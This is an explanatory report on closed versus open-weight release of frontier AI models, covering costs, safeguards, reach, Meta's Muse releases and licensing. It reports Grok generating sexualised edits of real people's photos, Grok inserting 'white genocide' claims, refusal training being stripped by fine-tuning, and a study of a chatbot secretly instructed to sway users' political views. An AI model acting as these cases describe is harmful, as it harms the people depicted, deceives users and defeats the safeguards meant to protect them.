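# Releasing frontier AI models: closed release through large platforms compared with open-weight release

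## What a developer hands over under each kind of release

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the best of its day, able to write, program, read documents and work through long tasks. A company that has trained one must decide how others can use it. It can keep the model on computers it controls and let people send requests, often through a product they already use, such as a messaging app or a search engine. Or it can publish the model as files for anyone to download. People can use OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude only through a website, an app or other companies' software. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai have put their best-known models online for download. The decision affects who can compete with the developer, who can see how people use the model, and who can step in when somebody uses it to do harm.

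### Weights, and what it takes to run them

The files consist mostly of the model's weights, a very long list of numbers set during training. The developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model and, after each batch, adjusts the weights slightly so that the model predicts the text a little better. The weights stay fixed once training ends. The weights and a short description of how to combine them make up the model, and a computer needs nothing else from the developer to produce an answer.

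Running a model means loading its weights into the memory of specialised chips, which use them to do arithmetic. Software splits the user's text into tokens (short words or pieces of words), turns these into numbers and uses the weights to calculate a probability for every possible next token. It then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

The memory this takes is roughly the number of weights times the bytes used to store each one. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates the hardware cost for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, the model fills 810 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip holds 80, so the weights alone need eleven chips. A conversation of the maximum length takes another 123 gigabytes, which raises the total to twelve. At about $25,000 per chip, that is $300,000,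 not counting servers, electricity or salaries. Storing each weight in one byte lowers the minimum to eight chips and $200,000. The prices date from early 2025 and the model is now old, but the same calculation still applies.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, but not everyone has the hardware to run a large one. Small models, such as a version of DeepSeek's R1 with 8 billion weights, can fit on a personal computer. People who lack the hardware for a large model can rent machines by the hour or pay a hosting provider, which runs the model on its own machines and sells access to it.

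### What the user receives

A user of a chat product gets a text box and answers. The company usually adds its own instructions to every conversation and filters both the user's input and the model's output. Solaiman and colleagues warn that an interface can hide these instructions and filters, so a user who meets a refusal may be judging the filter rather than the model. The company can also replace the model without telling anyone.

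An API, an interface for software instead of people, gives access to the hosted model with less of the product around it. A business's program sends text and gets text back, and the business pays by the token. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million tokens sent and $40 per million received. Some developers also sell fine-tuning through an API, which is further training that changes how a finished model behaves. The customer supplies examples, and the provider does the training and keeps the altered copy. The customer can build a great deal on an API without holding the weights, and the provider can slow or block the account at any time.

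A user who downloads an open-weight model receives the weights, normally some code for running them, and a licence, and needs no further contact with the developer. The user can run the model on a machine with no internet connection, keep the exact same version for years, fine-tune it, or compress it by storing each weight less precisely. Hospitals and banks can run the model on their own machines, so patient or client records never leave the building. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that publishers of open models generally give up access to the user feedback and logged conversations that companies with closed models learn from.

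### The range of options

The practice of ranking releases by openness goes back to Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Solaiman works at Hugging Face, which hosts models for download. The paper's six levels, based on systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022, are fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. At the more open levels, outsiders can study and audit more, and the developer has less control.

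Staged release doesn't quite fit in that list, because it is a schedule rather than an amount of access. OpenAI released its 2019 language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, and studied possible harms in the meantime. Stability AI tried something similar in 2022 with the image generator Stable Diffusion, offering a hosted version before the weights, but the weights leaked twelve days later.

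Today's release options range roughly from internal use to full open source. With internal use, only the developer's staff work with the model, and outsiders may not know it exists. Next comes trusted access, which gives a model's riskier abilities only to vetted users. A public API opens the model to any paying customer in a supported country. Platform release puts a closed model inside a product that already has a very large user base. Open-weight release publishes the model's weights, and full open source also publishes the training data and code.

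Solaiman's gradient has no separate level for platform release. Its "hosted access" level covers both ChatGPT and a small image generator, because the gradient classifies releases by what users receive, not by how many users there are. Solaiman and colleagues address scale in the 2025 paper, arguing that wider access brings in more people who benefit and more who intend harm, and raises the cost of monitoring them all.

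### Why open weights are not open source

Companies and journalists often call any downloadable model "open source". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, objects because it expects open source to give people four freedoms: to use, study, modify and share a technology without asking permission. Its *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) argues that weights alone provide these freedoms only in part. Users can adjust the model and observe what it does, but they cannot rebuild it differently or trace why it behaves as it does. To count as Open Source AI, a release must also include the training code and either the training data or a detailed account of how the developer assembled it.

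The organisation gives a good example, though it campaigns for openness and so can be expected to ask for more. Researchers working with Olmo, a fully open model from the institute Ai2, inserted new information into the training data and observed how the model memorised or forgot it, an experiment nobody can run with the weights alone.

Very few prominent models would meet the definition. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the account of training data the definition requires. Mozilla also promotes open AI, so this finding goes against its own interests.

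In the lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026), a researcher who builds open models, divides their licences into permissive ones, which let people modify and resell the models almost freely, and custom ones, which attach conditions. DeepSeek's models and OpenAI's gpt-oss have permissive licences. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has a custom licence that requires companies selling access to the model to get a separate agreement once they pass $20 million in revenue. Courts have tested few of these terms.

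### The two routes side by side

For most purposes the comparison that matters is between platform release and open weights. The table gives the default position under each.

| | Platform release of a closed model | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|
| Who can run it | The developer and the hosts it chooses | Anyone with the files and enough hardware, including hosting providers |
| Who can alter it | The developer; customers only through whatever fine-tuning it sells | Anyone with the skill and hardware, who can also remove safeguards |
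| Who can see its use | The developer, the platform's owner or both, depending on their arrangement | Whoever runs it; by default the developer sees nothing |
| Who can change it later | The developer, for every user at once | The developer can publish a new version, which each user may ignore |
| Who can withdraw it | The developer or the platform's owner | Nobody completely; websites can stop offering it, but existing copies still work |
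| Who can charge for it | The developer and the platform's owner | Anyone who runs it for others, within the licence |

Much of the right-hand column follows from five properties of open models that Kapoor and colleagues identified: wider access, easier customisation, the ability to run locally, no way to take the model back, and weak monitoring. They add that a developer could still arrange for dedicated hosting providers, which know which models they are running, to watch for abuse. Such an arrangement would not cover copies on private machines.

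The left-hand column lists powers, which a company may not use or may use badly. A company that can see a conversation can still easily miss a problem in it, particularly if it handles a vast number of conversations in dozens of languages.

### Safeguards in the weights and around them

Developers can build safeguards against misuse into a model's weights or into the system around a hosted model. For model-level safeguards, the developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, or removes hazardous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. System-level safeguards include filters on requests and answers, identity checks, usage limits, and staff who close accounts. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest summarising an MIT Technology Review article, Anthropic automatically screens queries for signs of hacking or biological-weapons work and can shut down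 the accounts behind them.

System-level safeguards do not carry over when someone downloads the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) identifies the controls in an ordinary risk plan that fail once weights are public: deciding who gets access, monitoring, user checks, filters and the ability to roll back a bad version. It describes safety training as the only mitigation that continues to apply. That is slightly overstated, because the framework also recommends filtering the training data, and the effect of that stays in the weights too. The assessment is still striking because Z.ai, which wrote the framework jointly with the safety organisation Concordia AI, publishes open-weight models itself.

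After an open-weight release, the safety training that remains is in files that other people can edit, and researchers have repeatedly removed refusals with a small amount of fine-tuning. A hosting provider can still put its own filters around an open-weight model, although a user who dislikes them can go elsewhere. A developer that sells fine-tuning on a closed model also gives its customers a way to weaken the safety training.

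A developer can sell one model on different terms to different users, as Anthropic does with its current top models, only if it keeps the weights. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable is available to all users and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Mythos is available to organisations that apply through a verification programme for work in those fields.

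### The trade-off, and how to measure the added risk

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the broadest attempt at a common position. More than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries, contributed to or advised on this review of the evidence. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude that open weights help research and innovation, especially for people with fewer resources, but also make safeguards easier to remove and monitoring harder, and that nobody can recall a release. They say the benefits may outweigh the added risk for models that are not capable enough to be dangerous, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate. They offer no general verdict on models that are capable enough to be dangerous, and the report makes no policy recommendations.

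Kapoor and colleagues proposed that people assess open models by their marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds to what closed models and older technology, such as web search, already make possible. If criminals can already get fluent phishing emails for pennies, one more model that writes them adds almost no risk. When Kapoor and colleagues checked the research on seven kinds of misuse in February 2024, they found that most studies had never made this comparison. Models have become far more capable since then, so the finding is better read as a criticism of method than as reassurance.

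The subtraction is hard to carry out, partly because people can disagree about both terms. For the world with the release, Tse and colleagues argue for testing the most dangerous version that a well-resourced group could make by fine-tuning the model, rather than the model as published. The world without the release is just as hard to define, because it includes every model that others have already published, so each release makes the next one look less harmful. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can build up in this way. If a developer may publish anything that raises the yearly chance of some disaster by less than one percentage point, ten releases that each add half a point would all pass, and together they would add five points.

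### Closed does not have to mean mass-market

A developer can use both kinds of release. OpenAI sells access to its GPT models and in August 2025 also published the weights of two others, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Meta, too, has published a small model distilled from its larger Muse model (trained on its outputs), as Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes. A developer can also open a single model in stages. Z.ai first let vetted security partners examine GLM-5.3, then opened wider access and an API, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but can't make the model closed again afterward.

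Keeping the weights doesn't commit a company to selling to everybody. In September, Anthropic released the previous versions of its two closed models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 was generally available, while Mythos 5.1 stayed with vetted partners in areas like cybersecurity and life sciences. A model is closed if its developer keeps the weights, however many people can use it. An open-weight model can also reach a mass market if another company builds it into a product. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 provides for this by requiring products with more than 100 million users to show the model's name on screen.

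## How closed models reach very large populations through existing products

With most new software, people have to hear of it, install it, create an account and remember to come back. A company that puts an AI model inside a messaging app or a search engine skips nearly all of this, because its users did those things years ago for other reasons. In its *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Meta said that 3.6 billion people used at least one of its apps each day. Its finance chief, Susan Li, told investors that Meta's "distribution advantages" would let it serve these users valuable AI products "regardless of whether our models are on the frontier". Li was defending very large spending and had a motive to sound confident, but her statement is unusually plain about the appeal of platform release, which is that a company with enough users may not need the best model.

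### How a platform release works

An ordinary update can add an AI assistant to an app that is already on the user's phone. Because the user is already signed in, they need no new account or password.

Meta put a button for Meta AI inside its apps, and says people now use the assistant most in WhatsApp. *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (Haynes, 2026) describes how Google is merging traditional Search, AI Overviews (written summaries above the links) and AI Mode (a chat version of Search) into one product. People can then get an AI answer from the usual search box without choosing an assistant, which is one reason defaults have become a competition issue. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, credits AI with driving growth in search queries. That growth was the fastest in five years, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

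When a user sends a question, the company's servers pass it to whichever model the company has selected, so engineers can give everyone a new model by changing the selection. They can try the new model on a small share of users first and then raise the share to 100%, and users don't have to download anything. Meta's Muse Spark model now powers Meta AI in all of the company's apps, according to PYMNTS's *Meta’s AI Is Delivering but Comes With a Hefty Price Tag*, and sessions per user rose by a double-digit percentage after the change. By July, Meta was reporting 60% more daily users of the assistant. Meta also rebuilt the assistant when it changed the model, so the new model may not explain all of the growth.

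A platform can also supply personal context. A Google account may hold ten years of email, calendar entries and searches. An assistant with permission to read them can answer "when does my flight leave?", while a rival without that access has to ask the user for the booking.

The company can see which answers people rephrase, copy or abandon, and use this data to find faults and choose between versions. Where its terms and the law allow, it can also train the next model on the conversations. A company can choose to give up some of this data. Meta has added an incognito mode to WhatsApp and the Meta AI app for conversations that Meta says even it can't see.

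### How many people use these assistants

An assistant is often available to many more people than use it. Veiga (2026), in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, reported an average of 3.64 billion daily users of Meta's apps and more than 10 million people with accounts for Muse, the personal agent Meta launched in August. The gap is partly due to Muse being only two months old and having accounts only in the US and Canada. For Meta AI, the older assistant inside the apps, Mark Zuckerberg announced a billion monthly users in May 2025. Meta reported a 60% rise for the assistant this July but gave no starting number, so outsiders can't calculate a newer total.

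In October 2025, Microsoft reported 900 million monthly users of AI features across all its products, but 150 million for its Copilot assistants. These figures are more than a year old, and the first includes people who may have used an AI feature only incidentally.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced on October 28 that the Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reported that the app had 650 million a year earlier and that Alphabet gave no figure for daily use. A monthly count includes people who asked only one question in four weeks. Since October 9, free accounts have had only Flash-Lite, the lightest model in the range, and consumers must pay for the much stronger Gemini 4 Argon. Google at first offered its most capable model, Gemini 4 Carbon, only to a group of trusted cyber defenders. The largest audiences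 may therefore be getting a model some way behind the frontier.

ChatGPT has the largest audience by the stricter measure of weekly users. Adam Fry, who runs OpenAI's consumer products, said in early November that it had 1.2 billion, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). A month later OpenAI said that more than 100 million of them pay, according to a Bloomberg report cited in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*.

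ChatGPT reached a very large population without relying on an older platform. OpenAI launched it as a website in November 2022, and it had a million sign-ups in five days and a billion users after three years and eight months, according to 문 (2026), *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성*. Facebook took longer to reach a billion. AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) gives six years, and The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* gives eight and a half. They probably count from different dates, since Facebook opened to Harvard students in 2004 and to the general public in 2006.

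An existing platform helps a model reach users faster, but a product that people want badly enough can reach them without one. Having a platform may matter more now that several assistants are good. Rijo cites estimates by the measurement firm Comscore that ChatGPT's share of US prompts across seven assistants fell from 70% to 50% between January and June 2026, while the share of Google's Gemini rose from 17% to 30%. Comscore published no panel sizes or margins of error, and better Gemini models could explain part of the shift.

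### What reach does to harm

The number of people a fault harms is the number of users multiplied by the share of them it affects. If a hypothetical assistant has a billion weekly users and a fault affects one in 100,000 of them each week, say by giving dangerous advice about a medicine, it affects 10,000 people a week. In a product with a million weekly users, the same fault would affect ten.

The number of people affected over a year stays at 10,000 if the fault always hits the same people, perhaps because they all take the same drug, and approaches 520,000 if it hits people at random.

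Faults this rare are also hard to find before launch. To have a 95% chance of seeing this one, testers would need to simulate a week of realistic use by about 300,000 users. A company with a billion users may therefore discover its rare faults only after launch, and a server-side switch can expose every user to them on the same day. Small benefits also add up across so many users, and a correction on the server reaches all of them at once. Users of open weights run many different versions, so neither a new fault nor its correction reaches them all at once.

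### Grok's image editing on X

The fault in that hypothetical is an accident that occurs in a rare case. In the winter of 2025 to 2026, however, a closed model on a large platform caused harm by doing what its users asked. The model was the image generator of Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which also owns the social network X. xAI has published the weights of some older Grok language models, but the image generator ran only on xAI's servers.

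In late December 2025, X added a button that let users edit pictures with Grok, including ones other people had posted. Users could also reply to a photo and ask Grok to change it. Many asked it to put women in bikinis or transparent clothing. Grok's account posted the result as a public reply, where the woman and her followers could see it.

Software for making fake nudes already existed, much of it built on open-weight image models, but users had to find it, run it or pay for it, and then find an audience for the picture. On X, a user could generate and publish the picture with one short reply. The marginal risk came mostly from combining generation and publication in one product, and very little from any advance in the model.

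The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns against online abuse, estimated in January 2026 that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group has a history of conflict with X, which sued it in 2023 in a case that a judge dismissed, but its method was simple enough to check. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok had posted in that time, classified them with the help of an AI tool, found that about 65% were sexualised, and scaled up the results. Chance could shift the 3 million estimate by only about 1%, but it could shift the figure for children by about a fifth in either direction because that figure rests on roughly 100 images in the sample.

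The estimate depends far more on the definition than on the sampling. The group counted people in underwear or swimwear as well as in sexual poses. The New York Times estimated that 1.8 million of 4.4 million images produced over nine days were sexualised images of women. The group also didn't look at the requests behind the images, so its total includes both altered photos of real people and images of invented people, and isn't a count of victims. Even so, both estimates found that sexualised images made up a large share of the feature's output, far more than one in 100,000.

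On January 9, X limited Grok's image replies to paying subscribers, who could still make abusive images. On January 14, it announced that Grok's account on X would no longer edit photos to show real people in revealing clothing, even for subscribers, and that it would block such images in countries where they are illegal. Reuters reporters who tested Grok later that month still got sexualised pictures from most of their requests, including some where they had told Grok that the person did not consent.

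Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within days and restored access after X gave them assurances. The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on January 12, followed by California's attorney general on January 14 and the European Commission on January 26. The Commission is examining, among other things, whether X properly assessed the risks before it built Grok's features into the network. All of these authorities could question a single company, which regulators could not expect to do with a downloaded model. That company had every control listed in the closed-model column from the first day, but it used them only after Grok had generated millions of images.

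### Whether a popular assistant could quietly move opinion

People may never notice that an assistant has been slanting its answers, whereas victims of a fake nude can see what has happened to them. In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated topics such as baseball and sinus treatments. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. A more careful company or employee could try the same thing less obviously.

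In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how well a chatbot could covertly persuade people who were using it for their own purposes. Earlier experiments had found chatbots very persuasive, but nearly all of them paid people to discuss a chosen political topic. Velez and colleagues built a chatbot with web search, voice and a phone app, running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants who already used an assistant could bring a summary of their preferences from it, to stand in for the personal context that a platform already has.

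After four weeks of getting used to the chatbot, 3,160 people entered the main eight-week experiment in one of three randomly assigned groups. One group used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against each person's existing view on universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The control group and the third group used the normal chatbot, but the third group also had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during a final survey.

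Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In votes on a $1,500 monthly payment, these effects equal 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The 1-point effect is uncertain because its 95% confidence interval, −1.6 to 3.7 points, includes zero.

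The main obstacle was that basic income rarely came up. After five weeks only a third of the covert group had seen it mentioned, so Velez and colleagues added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which raised the share to 60%. Rarity doesn't explain everything, because even people who got the covert argument moved by an estimated 0.068 standard deviations, far less than after an open conversation. The passing mentions were shorter, with a median of 54 words against 212 in the open chat. People also answered the questions right after the open chat, which gave it an advantage. When Velez and colleagues looked only at people for whom the subject had had a chance to come up in the last 24 hours, the covert effect rose to 0.099, still under a third of the open one.

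The covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and was slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues see this as a commercial deterrent, since users who feel manipulated can leave. That seems right for a standalone chatbot, but it is less clear for an assistant built into the messaging app that all of a person's friends use.

The experiment is good evidence against the more alarming forecasts, in which a line of hidden instructions swings an electorate, but it can't show what would happen with a billion users. If the 1-point estimate held at that scale, 10 million people would change their minds, with a confidence interval from 16 million moving away from the intended view to 37 million moving toward it. An effect this small could still decide a close election, even though a study of 3,160 people can't measure it reliably.

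The estimate also might not carry over to other cases. Few Americans have firm views on basic income, so their views on abortion or immigration would probably be harder to shift. The participants knew they were in a study, and they were paid to have at least ten conversations a week, which gave the chatbot more chances than usual to persuade them. But the effect could also be larger elsewhere, because Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions. A company could train a model to persuade, continue for years, and draw on a far longer history with each user.

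The experiment also differed from what a manipulative company would do. Each of the 3,160 participants, spread across three states, was given arguments against their existing view, so supporters and opponents were pushed in opposite directions. A company with an agenda would push everyone the same way, and people whose views had shifted would talk to others whose views had shifted too. If the company also ran a social network, it could adjust what they saw in their feeds. The experiment studied participants separately, so it could not measure these effects.

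## Why developers keep a model closed, publish it, or do both

Meta can offer a closed model to billions of people, but in October 2026 it also published the weights of a large model. Whether publishing weights makes sense for a company depends mostly on what else it sells. A developer that earns most of its revenue from access to its model gives away its main product when it publishes the weights, while one that sells advertising, chips or cloud computing may lose very little.

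### How closed models earn money

Subscriptions and API fees bring in the most when nobody else can sell the same model. Suppose a model costs $500 million to train and $1 per million tokens to run (both figures are invented). If the developer is the only seller and charges $3, it recovers the training cost after 250 trillion tokens. If the weights are public, hosting providers that spent nothing on training can sell the same model for $1.20. If the developer matches that price, it needs 2,500 trillion tokens to recover the training cost.

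Meta's assistant can pay for itself without charging users if it keeps them in apps where Meta sells ads. *Meta Sparks A Price War* points out that Meta and Google can subsidise their models this way, while labs that depend on API fees and subscriptions can't. Meta also wants to charge its heaviest users. In the August essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg promised free versions for billions of people and an auction in which others could buy more computing power.

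### What a developer gains by publishing weights

Nvidia sells chips to companies that run models, so a good free model gives more of them a reason to buy chips. Amazon rents out computers, some with chips it designed. In *Podcast #21*, Lambert (2026) describes both companies as trying to commoditise models, which means making them cheap and interchangeable. Customers can then spend more of their money on computing.

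Publishing weights also attracts developers, who write tools for the model, adapt it to new tasks and get used to working with it. A model doesn't have to be the best to attract them. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, observes that companies and developers adopt Western open-weight models far more than Chinese ones of similar size and performance, even though the Chinese models are usually released first.

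A free model can also pressure rivals to lower their prices. Zuckerberg has complained that other labs charge "very high margins", and a customer with a usable alternative can more easily refuse to pay them. Companies that earn their money from other businesses can afford this tactic more easily than the labs they undercut.

Another motive for publishing a model is influence abroad. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wants the centre of open AI development to stay in the United States and expects developers in China to use Meta's open model. Lambert reports that Amazon's chief executive has told investors that customers want a good open model and worry about depending on China. Both companies also have a commercial reason to present their products as a matter of national interest.

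Lighter regulation is probably a weaker motive for publishing a model than it appears. The EU's AI Act excuses open-source models from some documentation duties, and Kitson presents Meta's release as fitting that exemption. But Constantin (2026) explains in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the exemption doesn't apply to models the law classifies as carrying systemic risk. Those models are likely to include the most capable ones.

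### From Llama to Muse

Meta released its first Llama model in 2023 and was the best-known American publisher of open weights for two years. In 2024, when Meta sold almost no access to its models, Zuckerberg explained that it could publish them because "releasing Llama doesn't undercut our revenue". *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models* contrasts this remark with the position of companies that sell access.

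Llama 4 disappointed many developers in April 2025, and critics accused Meta of training it on test questions, which Meta denied. That June, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and hired its co-founder, Alexandr Wang, to run a new AI group (*Life After Llama*). In July, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). According to *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* (Griffin and Wagner, 2026), Meta then began building models it could keep proprietary and charge for.

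In an interview for Cheeky Pint's *Muse Wonder* (2026), Zuckerberg recalled committing something like $100 billion or $200 billion before seeing the new models. Advertising can cover that for a while, but spending so much gives Meta a strong reason to find customers who will pay for the models.

The new models came out quickly in 2026, under both kinds of release:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Release |
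|---|---|---|
| April 8 | Muse Spark | Closed; in Meta AI, with an API preview for selected users |
| July 9 | Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed; API for outside developers |
| Early August | Muse Spark 1.2 | Closed at first |
| August 10 | Muse Glimmer | Open weights, permissive licence |
| September 2 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed; Meta undecided about the weights |
| Around October 12 | Muse Wonder | Closed |
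| October 15 | Muse Spark Open | Open weights of a modified Muse Spark 1.2, custom licence |

Developers who had built on Llama were worried when Meta kept the first Muse Spark closed. Wang said in May that the model was unsuitable for open release. When Meta launched version 1.1 in July, Zuckerberg described the aim as strong models "at very low cost", according to Fortune (2026). By then Meta was competing for API customers, which it had not needed in the Llama years.

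Meta returned to open weights cautiously with Muse Glimmer, the small distilled model. SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) gives its size as 30 billion weights, about a twenty-seventh of Muse Spark Open's. On the day it released Glimmer, Meta also promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 "in the next few weeks", as Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) put it. Meta published them a little over nine weeks later.

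### What changed between May and October

Meta published a modified version of Muse Spark 1.2 as Muse Spark Open, rather than the first Muse Spark, which Wang had called unsuitable. Version 1.2 came out four months after the first and was presumably more capable. If the worry in May was about capability, the newer model should have been more worrying, so something else must have changed for Meta to publish it.

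One change was extra safety training, which makes the model harder to misuse when it runs without system-level safeguards, according to the model card Meta published with the weights. The card also recommends that companies add their own safeguards. Lambert estimates that the training lowered the model's score on a general index of ability by about one point, which would be a small loss if the protection survives other people's fine-tuning.

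Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) also reports that the model met the thresholds for release in the company's Superintelligence Scaling Framework, which covers the most severe risks. Meta wrote the thresholds, ran the evaluation and made the decision. For the first Muse Spark, it had used its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which concentrates on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Anyone comparing the two decisions would need to know whether the thresholds had changed along with the name.

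The October 15 model card included some results, but Meta said only that the full evaluation report would come "soon". People could therefore download the model before outsiders could study the full evidence for releasing it. This order matters more for open weights because Meta can't recall them if the report reveals a problem. Meta has written a full report for a closed model, the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, which runs to more than 100 pages.

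Before Meta released Muse Spark Open, Moonshot had released Kimi K3 in July and Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in August. Lambert places Meta's model behind both. Someone looking for the most capable downloadable model to misuse would already have had better options, which lowers the marginal risk of Meta's release. Meta did not give this as its reason, but the argument was much weaker in May, before either model was out.

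### The licence for Muse Spark Open

Glimmer has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but Meta wrote a new licence for the larger model, Muse Spark Open. Developers can adapt Muse Spark Open and put it in their own software without a fee, but a company that sells it as a hosted service needs a separate agreement once its gross revenue passes $20 million over twelve months (Riley, 2026, *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*). Products must carry a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label, and the licence forbids military and critical infrastructure uses.

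Lambert gives the threshold as $20 million a month, twelve times Riley's figure. A hosting provider with revenue of $5 million a month would need an agreement by Riley's account but not by Lambert's. In either case, only the larger hosts must negotiate, and they are the most able to undercut Meta's own API. Glimmer has no such clause, perhaps because it runs on a personal computer, which leaves hosts with little to sell.

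The separate agreements could also give Meta a share of the hosts' revenue, as similar terms do for other developers. Wang has also said he hopes that people who start with the open model will later scale up, presumably to models that Meta charges for. But they can just as easily move to Anthropic's models or stay with the free one.

Lambert thinks the licence could hold the model back. Lambert reads its conditions as also covering the model's outputs, which makes it unclear whether developers can safely train other models on those outputs. This seems hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's defence of distillation two months earlier. Chan (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* that Zuckerberg wanted to protect the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Lambert expects many users to ignore the terms and Meta to pursue only flagrant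 violations.

### Whether a better closed model comes first

Meta released the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 after Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder were both out. This timing suggests that a company publishes a model once it has a better one to sell. Wang gave a similar explanation, saying that security and performance are the reasons Meta generally doesn't publish its most advanced technology.

But Meta promised the weights on August 10, when version 1.2 was still the newest Muse Spark it had released. Version 1.3 came out 23 days later, so Meta was almost certainly training it when it made the promise. The rule would still hold if it counted unreleased models, but then it would be nearly impossible to disprove, because a large lab nearly always has a better model in training.

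Other companies also don't follow the rule that developers publish a model once they have a better closed one. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have published their best-known models without waiting to replace them. But Anthropic replaced its first Claude models years ago and still keeps their weights private.

When a company releases a better closed model, paying customers move to it, so the company loses fewer sales by publishing the old one. It still needs something to gain from giving the old model away. Meta hopes to gain developers, influence and future customers. Anthropic has no advertising or cloud business for an open model to support, and a free older Claude could compete with its cheaper paid models.

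A safety policy could produce the same delay, since an older model has had more testing and competitors may have matched it. Meta's decision on whether to release Muse Spark 1.3 could help distinguish the commercial explanation from the safety one. Muse Wonder has now overtaken Muse Spark 1.3, so the commercial case for keeping it closed is weaker than it was in September. If Meta held it back because it failed a published safety threshold, that would be good evidence that the thresholds affect decisions, but a release would be consistent with either explanation.

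### How other developers have chosen

Amazon shut its AGI lab in July, then surprised observers on December 1 by releasing Ergo, a large open-weight model. Amazon could earn money by renting out machines to run Ergo, and the model's revenue-sharing licence could also bring in money from rival hosts that sell it. Lambert says a crucial question is whether such sharing brings in enough money to last.

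Alibaba runs a large cloud business and has published many of its Qwen models, but it kept its flagship Qwen4-Max closed in November. Owning a cloud therefore doesn't determine whether a developer publishes a model. A model that customers can get from only one cloud may bring in more business than one they can run anywhere.

The French company Mistral sells hosting and customised models, often to European companies and governments that want a supplier outside the United States and China. Open weights make its offer more attractive to them because they can keep running the model if the relationship ends. Mistral announced its trillion-weight Large 4 in October before making the weights available, and Meta released the weights of a stronger model before Mistral released Large 4's.

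Z.ai's finances show how expensive publishing model weights can be for a company without another large business to fund it. In the prospectus for its January 2026 Hong Kong listing, Z.ai reported revenue of about 312 million yuan for 2024 and a loss of nearly 3 billion. More than 80% of the revenue came from installing models on customers' own systems. Publishing the weights advertises that service, but it also lets skilled customers install the models themselves. Investors were paying for most of the research. These figures predate Z.ai's recent models, so they describe its early finances better than its current ones.

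### The dispute between Huang and Amodei

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Anthropic's, Dario Amodei, have argued in public about whether openness makes AI safer, and each runs a company that profits from his answer. At a Paris conference in June 2025, Huang said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says about AI, and accused him of believing that AI is so dangerous that only Anthropic should build it. Huang argued that fields such as medicine become safer when people work in the open and others can check the results.

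Amodei called this description an outrageous lie. In a podcast interview that July, he said that Anthropic had never claimed that it alone should build AI, and that it wanted to set safety standards that other companies would feel pressure to match. He also doubted that openness means the same thing in AI as in ordinary software, because nobody can see how a model works by reading its weights, as a programmer can with source code. He cared about how good a new competing model was, and said somebody would still have to pay to host it.

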